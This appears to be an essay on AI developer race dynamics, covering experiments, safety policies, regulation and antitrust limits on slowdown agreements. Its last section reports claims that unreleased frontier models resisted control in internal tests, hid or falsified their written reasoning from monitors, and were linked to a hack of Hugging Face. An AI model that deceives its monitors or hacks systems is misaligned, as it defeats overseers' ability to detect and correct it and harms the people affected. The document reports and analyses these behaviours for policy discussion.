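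In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The race had a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so players could not plan to switch to unsafe play in the last round.

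The winner could lose everything to a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always played safe would expect 59 points each, while two who always played unsafe would expect 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

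Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer choices in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but did not find them. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, also did not predict how they played.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant played unsafe. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that the participant would too were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

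The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out the player's opening move (p = 0.113). In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe.

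The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. The 10% group took part later than most of the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. These differences could explain some of the gap between the two groups' results. Strangers risking a £2 prize are also a rough proxy for chief executives. Still, copying a rival's last move is common in repeated games, so it is plausible that developers do it too.

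### A race of months and a correction of years

Frontier developers release models much faster than courts and regulators usually react. Andon Labs' vending tests covered new Anthropic models in May, July and September 2026, and new OpenAI models in July, September and late November, or roughly one every two months from each company. The median window among the earlier cases was between a year and a half and two years, long enough for nine to twelve releases from each company at that rate.

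Leads between developers are harder to measure because they depend on the test. When models ran a vending machine alone, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out before May, seems to have led OpenAI's models until GPT-6 in September, a lead of at least three or four months on one narrow task. But in the competitive version of the same test, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 had already beaten Opus 4.7.

Assuming a constant exposure rate, a correction that takes two years on average has only a 22% chance of arriving before a six-month race ends. That is half the 44% needed to deter an unsafe developer in the example above, even if the correction takes away the prize. If corrections take three months on average, the chance is 86%. If the race lasts five years, even the two-year correction has a 92% chance of arriving in time.

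Some careless deployments are corrected too quickly to gain a lasting advantage. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update after five days, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after a crash. Both products had obvious faults and were already in public use. But a developer that shortens its safety tests may cause no visible harm for several releases, or cause harm inside its own laboratories, where the public cannot see it.

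### Could a lead of a few months decide the outcome?

A short lead matters much less if it gives no lasting advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first developer to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains a large advantage. The danger of a serious mistake is normally a reason to wait, but a developer that waits may come second, and it will suffer the catastrophe anyway if its rival causes one. Under these assumptions, developers deploy early however bad the catastrophe would be.

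AI that speeds up AI research could give the leading developer a decisive advantage. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. By the time its rival has an equally good model, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken six months, so the gap in capability has doubled. The rival is still only three months behind in time, however. The lead becomes decisive only if the leader can use the larger gap to stop the rival from catching up, for instance by taking its customers or persuading a government to restrict it.

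*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing is in a developer's or a country's own interest. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people assume, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a developer that speeds up may gain little ground and make the race more dangerous.

Experience so far mostly supports the sceptics. ChatGPT's share of US app users shrank despite its enormous head start, and Cruise failed despite starting paid robotaxi rides early. These markets look more like Han and colleagues' long race, in which income from current products matters more than a final prize.

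But those leads date mostly from before AI did much of the work of improving AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If that acceleration continues, past leads are a poor guide to future ones. Developers may also expect the race to be short and a lead to be decisive, which would give them the incentives of a short race even if they were wrong.

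### Does being careful pay?

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, so that others compete on safety too. The company has done well commercially. Karpf (2026), who is critical of Amodei, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and had made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Claude was stronger among businesses than among consumers.

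Businesses have good reasons to pay for some kinds of care. A bank that uses a chatbot wants it to keep customer data secure and follow instructions, and will notice if it doesn't. The bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because it would bear almost none of the harm. The share-price studies found a similar pattern, in which markets punished firms that hurt their own customers but not those that hurt outsiders. Strong sales to businesses are therefore better evidence that reliability is profitable than that preventing catastrophes is.

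Insurers could in principle charge careless developers higher premiums, but only if they are willing to cover the risk and can tell which developers are careful. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes this risk altogether won't offer developers lower premiums for reducing it.

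The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while none of the other five companies scored above a D. The top three also had three of the most popular chatbots, as one would expect if being careful helped developers compete.

Eight companies are too few to establish this. If grades and growth were unrelated, there would still be a one in four chance that one of the two companies with the top grade grew fastest. The causation could also run the other way, because rich companies can afford more safety researchers and more published reports. Gemini grew partly because Google could build it into Android phones. xAI was one of the companies with a D, yet Grok's share of US users grew rapidly during 2025.

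### Promises that depend on rivals

Changes to developers' own safety policies are more direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI said it would first check that the risk had changed and would announce the decision publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping would not make the world safer if less careful rivals continued.

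The argument for conditional safety promises may be right. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, a developer that stays safe against an unsafe rival earns almost nothing and does not stop the rival from winning. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that a company would break under pressure.

Conditional promises can let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. If three developers each promise to be as careful as their least careful competitor, one developer's shortcut releases the other two. Participants in the laboratory race behaved similarly when they responded to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. Each company also judges its rivals' conduct for itself, and has an interest in concluding that they went first.

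One recent decision points in the other direction. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. If safety was the real reason, the restraint was costly, because the company was heading for a potentially record-breaking share sale. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to delay.

### When one company's accident hurts them all

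A developer's carelessness can also damage its rivals. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described an industry's reputation as a commons, a resource that its companies share. If the public cannot tell which companies are careful, an accident at one lowers trust in all of them. Klein and Leffler made the same point about goods that buyers cannot tell apart.

Suppose five equally large developers share a reputation, and an accident at any of them would cost the industry $10 billion in lost sales and new restrictions. One developer could prevent an otherwise certain accident by spending $3 billion. The industry would gain a net $7 billion, but the developer would save only its own $2 billion share of the loss, so it would be better off not spending the money.

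Sharing a reputation gives careful companies a reason to put pressure on careless ones. American chemical companies tried to do this through a joint safety programme called Responsible Care, which they adopted after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Barnett and King found that accidents at one chemical company had been lowering the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the programme began. But King and Lenox found that Responsible Care members did not reduce their pollution any faster than companies that stayed out, at a time when the programme had no real penalties for breaking its rules.

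Responsible Care therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation better than it protected the public. Joint pledges by AI developers could have the same effect. They might lengthen the period in which exploitative deployments can outcompete careful ones, if customers and legislators relax because the companies say they are working together on safety.

### Reports, evaluators, lawsuits and licences

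Political institutions usually move far more slowly than AI developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet a neighbour. Four measures could help them act sooner.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those deadlines are short enough for a report to matter before a developer's next release. But a report helps only if it is complete, and Cruise left the most important fact out of its first report to the federal car-safety regulator. A developer may also fail to recognise an incident. A report does not by itself stop a developer from continuing, so the state still has to act on what it learns.

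In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Evaluators who work inside a company could find a problem before release, when customers and journalists can't see it.

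The value of evaluators depends on what they are allowed to do with their findings. If they can only advise the company, managers can overrule them, as OpenAI's managers did when testers warned that an update to ChatGPT felt wrong. Evaluators who can publish their findings or alert a regulator have more influence. They could also ease the conflict over information in the race models by confirming that a rival has kept its safety promises without revealing how capable its newest model is.

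Lawsuits can make developers pay for harm to outsiders, which customers rarely do, but they are slow. The jury in the Florida case against Tesla reached its verdict six years after the crash. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth $200 billion risks causing $1 trillion of damage, liability makes it bear at most a fifth of the possible loss. Compulsory insurance could raise that fraction and make developers pay sooner, if insurers were willing to sell it.

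A licence is the strongest of these tools, because the agency that grants it can stop a developer immediately. In the terms of Han and colleagues' model, a suspended developer can lose the prize as well as the current round's income. Cruise never recovered from losing its permits. But an agency can suspend a careful developer by mistake, and that developer could lose its place in the race within a few months. If licences cover only public releases, developers can still train and use dangerous models internally. President Trump has also opposed a slowdown, and the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China.

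### Agreements to slow down

Developers could also try to end the race themselves. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. According to Fudenberg and Koh, over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace frontier AI.

Amodei wants the US government to help leading developers agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also proposes several levels of agreement with countries such as China. He thinks a ban on clearly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, is the most achievable. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage.

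That argument is strongest if everyone slows by the same proportion, because the leader stays ahead, and weaker if one side can cheat unnoticed. Amodei uses missiles as his comparison, but progress in software is harder to count. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that an agreement can collapse if detection of cheating is slow or unreliable.

American companies also face a legal obstacle to agreeing to release products more slowly. Such an agreement looks a lot like a cartel, since it gives customers less than competition would. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defense that competitive bidding would make buildings and bridges less safe. The Court left Congress to decide whether competition in an industry is harmful.

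*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged developers would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and notes that nobody in Europe could grant one. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including these two by Amodei and Altman.

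Companies that support one another's proposals in public have not necessarily made an agreement, so the case may fail, but it could still discourage developers from talking to one another. Hanley and Rao (2026), however, argue in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* that the request for an exemption is a ruse and that safety talks can go ahead without one. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the companies that would set the limit on the pace of AI development would also profit most from keeping newcomers out.

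A government could reduce both problems by setting the limits itself. Companies would then not need to agree on them with each other, and officials could consult people who have no stake in the leading developers. In the meantime, developers could share safety test results, which poses much less of an antitrust problem than agreeing on release dates.

### Models that the public has not seen

In November 2026 there were signs that frontier developers were withholding their most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These people said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible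 to control in internal tests. Staff disagreed about whether the companies should keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Mills's sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the models, so it is hard to judge how serious the problems are. But if the reports are right, both companies are giving up some income for safety, contrary to the simplest race models.

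Holding back a release does not necessarily slow the race. A developer can use an unreleased model to write code and design its successor, so it may lose sales but keep its lead. Rivals also find it harder to see how far ahead it is, and Fudenberg and Koh found pacing hardest to sustain under that condition. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

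Outside evaluators may struggle with such models as well. Researchers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before acting. But Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

Customers cannot abandon an unreleased model, and a licence for public release would not cover it. Employees are therefore the people most likely to notice that a developer is taking too much risk. In the ACFE's survey of workplace fraud, employees supplied more than half of the tips that exposed fraud. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that their executives would choose profit over safety.
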